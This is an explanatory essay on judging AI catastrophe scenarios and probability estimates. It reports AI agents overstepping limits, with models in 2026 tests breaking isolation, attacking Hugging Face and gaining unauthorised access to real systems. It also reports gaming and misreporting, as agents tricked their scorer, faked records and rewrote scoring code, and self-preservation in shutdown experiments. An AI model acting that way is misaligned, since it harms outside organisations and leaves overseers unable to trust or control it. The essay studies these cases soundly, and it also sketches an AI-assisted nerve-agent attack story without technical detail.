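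The UK government stated in the register's 2023 edition that its scenarios are not predictions. They also don't try to cover everything. The government's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that officials choose representative risks so that they can plan for consequences that many disasters share, such as a long power cut. A scenario can therefore help officials stock the right number of generators even if it is wrong about what causes the power cut.

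Worst-case scenarios help planners only if they cover a broad enough range, because even a severe scenario can mislead planners who build everything around it. Britain's 2017 risk register had a very large scenario for pandemic influenza, but its scenario for a new infectious disease assumed no more than about 100 deaths. Covid-19 later killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. In its first report, in July 2024, the Covid-19 inquiry criticised the government for relying too heavily on the single influenza scenario, and for planning to cope with the effects of a disease instead of stopping its spread.

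The 2026 guide lists AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning one that builds up over years. The government assesses chronic risks by a separate method. Departments must also show how AI could make sudden emergencies worse, for example by automating cyber attacks.

### Several futures at Shell

In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack and his fellow planners at the oil company Shell gave managers several possible futures without attaching probabilities to them. They feared that managers would otherwise plan only for the most likely one. The aim was to test a plan, such as building a refinery, against every future and see where it failed.

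Wack recalled in 1985 articles for *Harvard Business Review* that his first set of scenarios was no use. It set out uncertainties that managers already knew about, and they did nothing with it. For the next set, the planners examined why the oil-exporting countries acted as they did. Some of these countries already earned more than they could spend, so they had little reason to keep increasing production for Western customers. The planners derived from this a future with scarce oil and a sudden jump in price. They also found that the comfortable forecast of cheap, plentiful oil required several unlikely things to happen at once. The price shock came in October 1973.

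Much of the evidence that this helped Shell comes from the planners themselves, and a single success is weak evidence that the method works. But the planners examined the reassuring story as closely as the alarming one. People arguing about AI seldom do this, even though the claim that AI will stay under control also depends on a series of steps.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

When scenarios come without probabilities, readers supply their own. Climate scientists had a long dispute about this problem. Around 2011, researchers agreed on four pathways for greenhouse gases up to 2100 to give climate models common inputs, but they didn't assign the pathways probabilities. The highest, RCP8.5, was named after the extra heating it would cause, 8.5 watts per square metre. It combined a large population with slow technical progress and heavy coal use, and its designers placed it near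 the top of the published range for a world without climate policy.

Many studies and news reports nonetheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual", which made its results look like what would happen unless governments acted. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticized this in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (*Nature*, 2020). They pointed out that the pathway required coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100, which exceeds some estimates of recoverable coal. They thought current policies would lead to about 3°C of warming, compared with nearly 5°C under RCP8.5. They also argued that presenting the worst case as the likely one makes the problem look harder to solve than it is.

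Christopher Schwalm and colleagues disagreed later that year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total emissions since 2005 had come within 1% of the pathway, and that it was still the best match up to 2050 under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on how one counted land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions were already below the pathway.

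The two sides were partly answering different questions. Schwalm and colleagues cared most about the period to 2050, when the pathways are still close together, while the coal objection is strongest after that. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged the likelihood of such high-emission scenarios to be low, given recent changes in the energy sector. It kept using them, and there are good reasons to. An engineer designing a sea wall needs to know what happens at the high end, and warming from natural feedbacks could turn out stronger than expected even if emissions are lower. The mistake was to treat a stress test as a forecast, and it took years to correct because the scenario had no stated probability to dispute.

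### Writers and underwriters

There are no loss records for catastrophes from advanced AI, and nobody can list every catastrophe that could happen. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes to deal with this by pairing scenario writers with insurance underwriters, who price risks.

Their model is an exercise that the US Treasury runs for terrorism insurance. In one round, insurers had to suppose that a car bomb containing radioactive caesium had exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. The Treasury specified the wind and the area of fallout, and the insurers estimated what they would have to pay. For AI, the procedure would run like this:

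1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a government body, writes one detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. A group of underwriters estimates how probable it is over a given period and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile the underwriters follow real events and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency combines the figures into a new estimate of the risk.
5. It publishes the story and the estimate.
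6. It writes another story, and the underwriters start again.

In an example from Carpenter and colleagues, a terrorist uses an AI system to find a nerve agent that is cheap to make. The terrorist gets into a laboratory, produces five vials and spreads the contents through twenty New York subway cars. About 5,000 people ride in those cars before the authorities close the subway.

The underwriters' two numbers are a frequency, λ, and an average loss, ξ. Their product is the expected loss per year. If an attack of this kind would happen once in 500 years and cost $50 billion, the expected loss is 0.002 × $50 billion, or $100 million a year. An analyst who doesn't write scenarios would notice only a share, π, of such risks, and so would underestimate the expected loss by (1 − π)λξ. If π is 0.3, the underestimate is $70 million a year.

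But that result follows from the model's assumptions that the underwriters' errors average out to zero and that the casual analyst is no better than they are at estimating imagined events. If the underwriters are as frightened as the writers, the exercise could overstate the risk instead, a problem Carpenter and colleagues call "hyperanxiety". They propose keeping the two groups apart, so that underwriters can read a lurid story and still assign it a probability close to zero. This would work only if the underwriters became more sceptical as the stories became more extreme, which the model also assumes.

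Nobody has yet reported a trial of the full procedure. The Atlanta exercise is a precedent for only half of it, since insurers mainly estimate losses and take the bombing as given. Estimating the probability of a new kind of AI catastrophe is much harder than estimating losses from a bomb in a city with known buildings and payrolls, which is ordinary underwriting. Underwriters have no claims data from which to learn that probability.

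A scenario's level of detail also causes difficulty, because the exact event it describes, such as a bomb at a particular corner on a particular morning in a particular wind, has almost no chance of happening. An underwriter needs to price all the attacks that resemble it, but Carpenter and colleagues don't say which details an attack must share to belong to that group. They also acknowledge that one catastrophe may trigger another, which their basic model leaves out, and that attackers or a misaligned AI could learn from published scenarios what defenders expect.

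### AI scenarios without probabilities

Other groups have followed Shell. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, argues that forecasting works poorly for AI, partly because experts disagree widely. It recommends choosing a few features of the world that matter for policy and combining their possible values. For example, the timeline to AGI might be business as usual, about twenty years or about five years, and making AGI safe might be easy, moderately hard or very hard, which gives nine scenarios. The combinations matter because an early arrival could be welcome if safety is easy but disastrous if it isn't.

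The number of possible combinations of features soon becomes unmanageable. One study that Convergence Analysis reviews has 486 combinations, and another has 15,116,544. The second study surveyed experts about each feature and used a computer to reduce the combinations to four clusters, but this makes the clusters only as reliable as the experts' forecasts. Convergence Analysis also concedes that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, and that someone must then decide which scenarios are likelier, so the method only postpones estimating probabilities.

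The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, applied a similar method to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether a binding international agreement exists. The answers can combine in 512 (2⁹) ways. The team discarded the combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories and revised them with 20 outside experts. It decided against giving likelihoods so that policymakers would take each future seriously.

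The credibility of the scenarios depends on why the team discarded other combinations, and the published reasons vary in quality. The team left out futures in which powerful, freely downloadable models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. That is a fair choice for a planning exercise, but it means the share of bad endings in the set is not evidence of how likely a bad ending is.

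The team also ruled out most cases that combine a developer at least a year ahead of everyone else with an American lead over China of less than a year. Both conditions can hold if the leading developer is Chinese, although they appear to conflict. The filter therefore removes a future that a policymaker might well want to examine.

Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project were among the 20 experts, and the team used *AI 2027* as a source for its computing power estimates. Where the two sets of scenarios agree, they therefore don't represent two independent opinions.

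### A checklist for credibility

Five tests come out of these practices. The table applies them to the subway attack.

| Test | The subway attack |
|---|---|
| The causal path is complete, from the first event to the harm | It ends with 5,000 people in contaminated cars and doesn't say how many die |
| No step contradicts known facts | AI has already produced designs for nerve agents, but a chemist would have to judge whether this attacker could make one |
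| The author states the conditions | It needs an AI that complies and a laboratory with the right stock, and it says so |
| Defences and human responses are part of the story | Winter explains the attacker's gloves and mask, but nothing explains why nobody at the laboratory notices |
| The author gives a reason for the cut-off | Nothing explains why the attack stops at five vials and twenty cars |

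The story does fairly well for a short illustration, and most of its gaps could be filled. Carpenter and colleagues partly fill one in a second version, in which a monitoring system spots the attacker's questions to the AI, and security agencies check laboratories and consider warning passengers. If the attack still succeeds against defences like these, the scenario is much more convincing than one in which nobody tries to stop it. Shell's analysis of the oil exporters is a good model for the first test because it gave them a motive for each action. For the second test, a reader can use published evidence on each step, such as the graded experiments on loss of control. A scenario that fails a test may need to be repaired rather than dismissed. One that passes all five is worth using to test a policy, but passing does not show how probable it is.

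The cut-off needs the most care when the harm is extinction. Excluding "highly unlikely extremes" makes sense for a government deciding how many generators to buy, because the country would survive a disaster larger than the one it planned for, but nobody would recover from extinction. Even a 0.1% chance of extinction, which would fall in the register's lowest band, amounts to about 8 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. Someone who dismisses an extinction scenario as too unlikely should therefore say what probability would be high enough to matter, and why. People who want to include the scenario also have to show what evidence distinguishes it from the countless other conceivable disasters with a probability of one in a thousand or less.

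## Breaking a story into steps and estimating its probability

Adding a detail to a story about the future can never make the story more probable. Suppose one story has an AI company losing control of a system in 2028, and another has it losing control in 2028 because of a stolen password. The second event is one way the first can happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet the version with the password often sounds more believable. A reader estimating the probability of a catastrophe story has to correct for this without dismissing every long argument as absurd.

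### Why detail persuades

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda to 142 undergraduates. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and had cared deeply about discrimination as a philosophy student. They asked the students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy.

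The researchers also tested whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller but not a feminist". They asked another 119 people to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When another group chose which statement they would bet on to win $10, the error rate fell to 56%.

A study of professional forecasters is closer to the problem of AI scenarios. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events, so the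 forecasters rated the longer story more than three times as probable as one of its parts. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody could have read the first as "suspension but no invasion".

Students made the same kind of error about natural disasters. They estimated a 2.2% chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, but a 3.1% chance of a California earthquake that caused such a flood.

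These gaps show that at least one estimate was wrong, but not which one. Mentioning the invasion may have made the suspension seem likelier than it was. Or it may have reminded people of a real danger that the other group had overlooked, in which case 0.14% was too low. Similarly, someone who becomes more worried after reading *AI 2027* may have learned of a route to disaster they had missed, or may only have been impressed by the detail. To find out, they can ask whether they can explain why their estimate of the general outcome changed without mentioning the story's characters and dates.

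Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so their error rates don't show how often people make these mistakes in daily life. They also found that students made fewer errors when asked for counts instead of percentages. When asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one, 65% of students gave the second group the higher figure. Only 25% did so when asked for the number of men out of 100, and 11% when they also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. For a catastrophe story, the equivalent is to imagine 1,000 possible futures and count how many contain the first event, then how many of those contain the second.

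### Imagining an outcome and listing its versions

Just imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Students who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did. Also asking students to explain the imagined result made no further difference.

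Carroll's second experiment, which asked 93 undergraduates to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team, had a less clear result. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win–loss record. Imagining an outcome therefore doesn't always make it seem more likely. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of similar studies, suggests that the effect occurs because people who imagine or explain an outcome temporarily assume it is true. They see how well it fits what they know, and pay less attention to the alternatives while they do so.

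Listing the ways an event could happen also usually makes it seem more likely, which is called the unpacking effect. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) proposes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. For example, "death in an accident" covers the same deaths as "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident", but the longer description usually gets a higher probability. Later experiments found that a list of untypical examples can instead make the event seem less likely.

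*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) reports the effect among doctors. The researchers described a 67-year-old heart attack patient to 52 experienced physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these must happen, so the averages should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%.

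The theory explains the excess with a short formula. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, write the judged probability of A, when B is the only alternative, as:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here *s* is support, or how strong the evidence for each description seems. Suppose four outcomes each have a support of 10, so each should get a probability of 25%. Someone who judges one of them against "anything else" should give the alternative a support of 30. If they give it only 15 because nobody has listed the other three outcomes, the judged probability becomes 10 / (10 + 15), or 40%, and judging all four outcomes this way gives a total of 160% instead of 100%.

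The problem nearly disappears when there are only two outcomes. Redelmeier and colleagues asked one group of medical students for the chance that a patient would survive his hospital stay, and another group for the chance that the same patient would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. So asking about a frightening outcome doesn't necessarily inflate its estimated probability. The estimate gets inflated when people compare a detailed possibility with a vague remainder, as a reader does after finishing a long story about extinction with no equally detailed story about humanity getting by. The researchers recommend describing the alternatives in the same detail.

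The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenario exercises as a way to make forecasters more open-minded, according to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a blog post about his work. In one exercise, experts worked through increasingly specific ways in which Canada could break up or stay together. Before the exercise, their probabilities added up to about 100%. Considering more futures made each one seem likelier, and the average total afterwards was 158% (Econlib, 2006).

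A total above 100% is easy to spot, and dividing each estimate by the total roughly corrects it. If the total is 158%, an outcome judged at 40% becomes 40/158, or about 25%. This assumes every estimate was inflated in the same proportion, which is unlikely if some stories had much more detail than others. Estimating the outcomes again is better.

### The chain rule

A more reliable method is to estimate the steps of a story separately and then combine them. For a story with *n* steps, A₁ to Aₙ, the chain rule of probability gives:

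P(all n steps) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(Aₙ given all the earlier steps)

If a story has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of 0.8⁶, or about 26%. It will probably not come true, even though each step seems likely. Readers who judge a story by how natural each step feels will overestimate its probability.

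The word "given" in the formula matters because two people can agree on the probability of each event alone and still give the story very different probabilities. Suppose two steps each have a 50% chance. If they are independent, so that the first has no effect on the second, the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. But if the second has a 90% chance once the first has happened, the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%.

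### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known use of the chain rule for AI risk is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimates the probability that AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by seeking power in ways nobody intended. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, engineering or political strategy. The systems must also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power would gain them. The table calls these "advanced planning systems" for short.

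| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can build advanced planning systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with damage above $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
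| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first premise is a forecast about technology, which Carlsmith based partly on his colleagues' work on when advanced AI might arrive. For the second, he argued that companies will want systems that can plan because planning is useful in so many jobs, but he gave a 20% chance that narrower tools would be enough.

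Much of the argument depends on the third premise, that safe systems will be much harder to build than flawed ones. Developers train an AI to score well on some measure of good behaviour, and the system may end up with an aim that fits the measure but differs from what they wanted. Power and resources help with almost any aim, so a system with a slightly wrong aim could have a reason to seek them. Testers can't try every situation the system will meet. Carlsmith nonetheless thought the premise was more likely false than true.

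Difficulty causes harm only if people deploy flawed systems, so the fourth premise is that they do, perhaps because of competition or because the systems behave well in tests. The fifth is that people fail to recover. Carlsmith gave this a 40% probability, since smaller disasters might come first and people would respond to them. The sixth is that a world run by AI systems would be a catastrophe, which he gave 95%.

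In a note dated May 2022, Carlsmith wrote that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He didn't give new figures for the premises. Using the figures in the table, raising the first premise to 100% and leaving the others unchanged would increase the product only to 7.9%. Faster progress in AI therefore could not account for the revision unless it also made later premises more likely, for example by leaving less time to solve the problem described in the third. Raising premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 60% would bring the product to about 12%.

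Open Philanthropy also published outside reviews of the report. The reviewers' own probabilities ran from a small fraction of 1% to more than 75%, so the method doesn't produce agreement. It is useful because two people who disagree can find the premise on which they differ most, which they couldn't do by comparing only their final estimates, such as 5% and 75%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks arguments of this form tend to give probabilities that are too low. He calls the error the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which a person lists many steps that an outcome seems to need, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies them and concludes that the outcome is very unlikely.

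One of his examples is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, including closer scrutiny, the first votes and the count of delegates. At 50% for each stage, the probability of surviving all six is 0.5⁶, or about 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

A single surprise doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But the calculation is flawed, because a candidate who has survived months of scrutiny and then won early primaries has shown that his support is solid, which makes him much more likely to survive the later stages than he seemed at the start. With invented figures of 50%, 70%, 80%, 90%, 90% and 90% for the same six stages, his overall chance is about 20%. Silver later wrote that his early figures for Trump were educated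 guesses and didn't come from a statistical model.

Conditioning properly is hard because it means imagining the world after each step. Carlsmith's fifth premise, for example, requires estimating how likely people are to lose power in a world where AI systems have already done more than $1 trillion of damage. In that world, the systems have already beaten the safeguards in place, which makes further failure more likely, but the damage has also alarmed governments, which makes it less likely. Anyone who invokes the fallacy to argue for a higher number should therefore say whether conditioning raises or lowers the probability at each step.

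A second source of error is reluctance to give any step a very high probability. Many people consider 80% a suitably modest way to say "almost certainly", but six steps at 80% each multiply to 26%, while six at 95% each multiply to 74%. The result also depends on how many steps the writer chooses. Someone who splits a single 80% claim into two parts and gives each part 80% lowers the result to 64% with no new evidence.

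The third error is to leave out other routes to the same outcome. Suppose three independent routes each have a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. A critic who examines each route alone and rejects it as improbable could miss a total risk nearly three times as large. Tversky and Kahneman similarly argued that people who judge by stories tend to favour an outcome that needs a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways.

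However, routes to catastrophe are rarely independent, and a long list of them is much less convincing if they all depend on the same doubtful step. Suppose all three routes need an AI that can deceive its testers, which has a 20% chance, and each then has an independent 25% chance of succeeding. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.75³), or about 12%. Adding more routes that need deception can't raise the total above 20%, and strong evidence against deception would make all of them less likely.

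### Which outcome needs the long chain

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the institute, reversed the argument in a 2022 essay, *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He argues that the good outcome is the one that requires a series of successes. The state of the world must allow people to use advanced AI well, researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organisations that build the AI must make good decisions. He calls ruin "disjunctive" because failure at any one of these points could be enough to cause it.

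If each of the three successes has a 50% chance and they are independent, humanity has a 12.5% chance of a good outcome. But this calculation can go wrong in the same way as a low estimate of catastrophe. A world with sensible governments probably has better-run AI companies too, so the successes are linked. Success at one might also make up for failure at another, for example if governments stop a company that makes bad decisions. Soares's essay fairly challenges the assumption that AI will be safe by default, but it doesn't establish that catastrophe is the default.

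A useful check is to calculate the probability of a good outcome as well as that of catastrophe. Someone who gets 5% for catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises, and 12.5% for a good outcome by doing the same with Soares's conditions, has 82.5% left over. Some of that may belong to outcomes between the two, such as a poor but recoverable future. If the person thinks such outcomes are less likely than 82.5%, at least one of the two estimates is too low, and they need to find out which.

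### Uncertainty about each step

Carlsmith gave one figure for each premise, but neither he nor anyone else is sure that 40% is right for the third. In October 2022, a writer using the name Froolow published *"Dissolving" AI Risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay replaced each figure with a range based on many people's estimates. A computer then picked a value from each range, multiplied the values and repeated the process many times. Most runs gave a low risk and a few gave a very high one. The essay's central estimate was about 1.6%, assuming that advanced AI arrives by 2070.

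A small invented example shows why this happens. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and the probability of each is either 10% or 90%, with no way to tell which. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 12.5%. The possible worlds look like this:

| Steps with a 90% probability | Share of possible worlds | Risk of catastrophe in such a world |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |
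| One | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| All three | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |

In half of these worlds the risk is below 1%. The geometric mean, which gives less weight to the few very high results, is 2.7%. Froolow is right that a single figure of 12.5% would hide this spread, because no world in the table has a risk close to 12.5%.

But the ordinary average of the eight worlds is still exactly 12.5%, and a person who doesn't know which world they live in should use that average when betting on whether the catastrophe will happen. So uncertainty about the steps changes the typical result but not the overall probability, at least when the uncertainties are independent. Reporting the geometric mean as the overall risk understates the danger implied by the same assumptions.

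The title refers to an earlier paper, *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, about why people have seen no sign of other civilisations. The method is more useful in that paper, which estimates the chance that there are no other civilisations. That chance can be substantial even if the average number of civilisations across all the possibilities is high. In the AI case, each run already gives a probability of catastrophe, so the average over the runs is the answer to the main question.

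The average does change if the uncertainties are linked. Suppose all three steps in the example depend on how hard AI is to control, so that their probabilities are either all 10% or all 90%, and both cases are equally likely. The overall risk is then either 0.1% or 72.9%, and the average is 36.5%. People who are pessimistic about one of Carlsmith's premises are often pessimistic about the others, so treating their doubts as separate could understate the risk.

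Another objection is that the model is too narrow. Carlsmith's premises describe one kind of catastrophe, in which deployed AI systems seek power before 2070. They don't cover terrorists who use AI, a nuclear war that AI helps to start, or a gradual loss of human influence in which no system seeks power. Trying thousands of values for the same six steps can't reveal a missing step or another route to catastrophe. To allow for this, an analyst can add an "other" category like the one Kaplan and Garrick proposed for nuclear accidents. If there is a 25% chance that the model has the wrong structure, and the risk in that case is 10%, a result of 1.6% becomes 0.75 × 1.6% + 0.25 × 10%, or 3.7%. Most of that comes from the "other" category, which has the least evidence behind it, so the analyst should show it separately.

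### Estimating one story from start to finish

Thomas Larsen's story of an AI that tricks someone into making and releasing a deadly virus is short enough to work through. All the probabilities below are invented to illustrate the method.

The first step is to remove details that don't affect the outcome, such as the human's job, the lie the AI tells or which city comes first. The next is to replace the story with an event that someone could check: "By the end of 2040, a disease released through the actions of an AI system outside its developers' control has killed at least a million people."

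The next task is to list the steps the event needs. An AI capable of planning such an attack must exist. It must pursue harmful aims that safety tests have missed. Someone must make and release the virus. The virus must then kill a million people despite the response. Steps that nearly always happen together should be merged, because splitting them can lead to the mistake of multiplying two modest probabilities for what is one claim.

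The next step is to look for other routes to the same event. For example, the AI might use automated laboratories and never need to trick anyone. This route shares its first two steps with Larsen's, so we can estimate those steps once and add the routes' probabilities afterwards. A terrorist using AI to make a virus would be a different event under this definition and needs its own estimate.

A reader can then estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened. For Larsen's route, if there is a 30% chance that someone makes and releases the virus, and a 40% chance that it then kills a million people, the chance of both is 12%. It also helps to write down the lowest and highest values that a well-informed person could reasonably defend for each figure.

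| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable enough AI exists by 2040 | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Given that, such an AI has harmful aims that tests miss | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Given both, it succeeds by tricking people | 3% | 12% | 30% |
| Given both, it succeeds through automated laboratories | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| **Probability of the event** | **0.07%** | **2.1%** | **20%** |

The middle result is 0.5 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.88 × 0.9), which treats the two routes as independent once the shared steps have happened. Larsen's route alone would give 1.2%, so a calculation without the laboratories would have omitted more than two-fifths of the estimated risk.

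The low and high columns are extreme because they assume that every guess is wrong in the same direction. Changing one input at a time, while keeping the others at their middle values, is more informative. Raising the figure for harmful aims from 5% to 50% raises the result from 0.5% to 5.2%. Changing any one of the other three inputs keeps the result between about 1% and 4%.

An honest report would include the middle estimate of about 2%, the range from 0.07% to 20%, the input that matters most, and the fact that the estimate covers only two routes. Someone with a week to improve the estimate should spend most of that week on the second row, looking for evidence of whether AI systems develop aims their makers didn't intend and whether tests detect those aims.

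## Checking each step against the evidence

The worked estimate of the virus story depended most on the chance that a capable AI has harmful aims that tests miss. Researchers have run experiments on that step and several others, and in 2026 AI agents broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Before using any of this evidence to change an estimate, a reader needs to know which step it supports and how well.

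Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three levels: observed mechanisms, plausible extrapolations and existential outcomes. An AI agent cheating on a test is an observed mechanism. The claim that a more capable agent would get past its supervisors in the same way is an extrapolation, and the claim that people would never regain control concerns an existential outcome. Each successive level is further from direct evidence and needs extra assumptions. A news story that reports a cheating agent under a headline about extinction skips the middle level.

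### How one review grades experiments

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, the review that judged loss of control "weakly plausible", deals mainly with the first level. The reviewers rated plausibility by the quality and direction of the evidence, because most write-ups of the experiments don't discuss probabilities and exact figures would be hard to justify.

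| Quality of evidence | Evidence supports the risk | Evidence is against the risk |
|---|---|---|
| High | Highly plausible | Highly implausible |
| Low | Weakly plausible | Weakly implausible |
| Very low | Speculative | Speculative |

Three reviewers separately judged the quality of each experiment by asking whether it measures the property it claims to measure, whether it covers the whole property, and whether the result would hold in the real world. They answered each question with "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided. A single "insufficient" makes a finding speculative. Otherwise, a finding is rated "highly" if it has at least two "reasonable" scores and "weakly" if it has fewer.

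In one experiment, Lynch and colleagues (2025) put 16 leading models in invented crises in which they faced shutdown, and models acted to preserve themselves. The reviewers answered "caution" to all three questions. Harmful action was the only way for a model to keep pursuing its goal, so the models may have been solving a problem rather than trying to survive. The crises were also sudden, so the experiment didn't test slower methods such as hiding abilities, and the setting was artificial. The result is "weakly plausible" evidence of self-preservation.

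### What the review found

| Property | Experiments | Rating | Stricter scoring | More lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (making and running copies of itself) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a wrong aim that looked right in training) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
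| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how its work is scored) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and whether it is in a test) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
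| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

The second column adds up to 25 because some of the 19 studies cover more than one property.

Strategic deception has the broadest experimental support, but most of the experiments instructed the model to pursue a goal or pushed it strongly towards deceiving. They show that models can deceive under such pressure, but not whether they would without it. In one experiment on reward hacking, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. In new tasks, the models sometimes rewrote the program that scored them, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened less than 1% of the time, but further training against cheating didn't eliminate it.

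The scale doesn't distinguish the properties well. Six of the eight have the same rating, and 79% of the reviewers' individual scores were "caution". The reviewers were unanimous on 60% of the scores, but some agreement is inevitable when most scores are the same. They chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favours striking positive results. They think this strengthens the verdict that the evidence is weak, since even a favourable selection earned no better rating. The selection also makes the number of positive studies poor evidence that the properties are common.

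The review didn't combine the eight ratings into an estimate for loss of control, because there is no tested model of how the properties combine, or of whether having all of them would be enough to cause it. It also covers only AI systems available up to mid-2025. The reviewers add that fully realistic tests of the most dangerous properties may never be possible, since nobody can responsibly let an AI try to escape.

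### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, several cybersecurity tests accidentally reached real targets. These incidents were in some ways more realistic than the experiments, but they lacked experimental controls.

In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises and intended to keep them separate from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as instructed. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. In their recorded reasoning, they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

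The attack is strong evidence that agents can take serious unsanctioned action and coordinate it over several days, but the evidence that they resist correction is weaker. Agents faked entries in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 records, though all the fakes METR found were small trials. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the investigators, reports that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. Some agents sacrificed their own runs to gather information for the others, which doesn't fit a simple drive for self-preservation.

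The investigation's agreed scope excluded whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's report that agents compromised more of its own systems after 13 July. METR relied heavily on one of the two models involved in the attack to read the records, and couldn't rule out that the model's account was misleading.

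After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The instructions wrongly stated that the models had no internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the open internet but concluded that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

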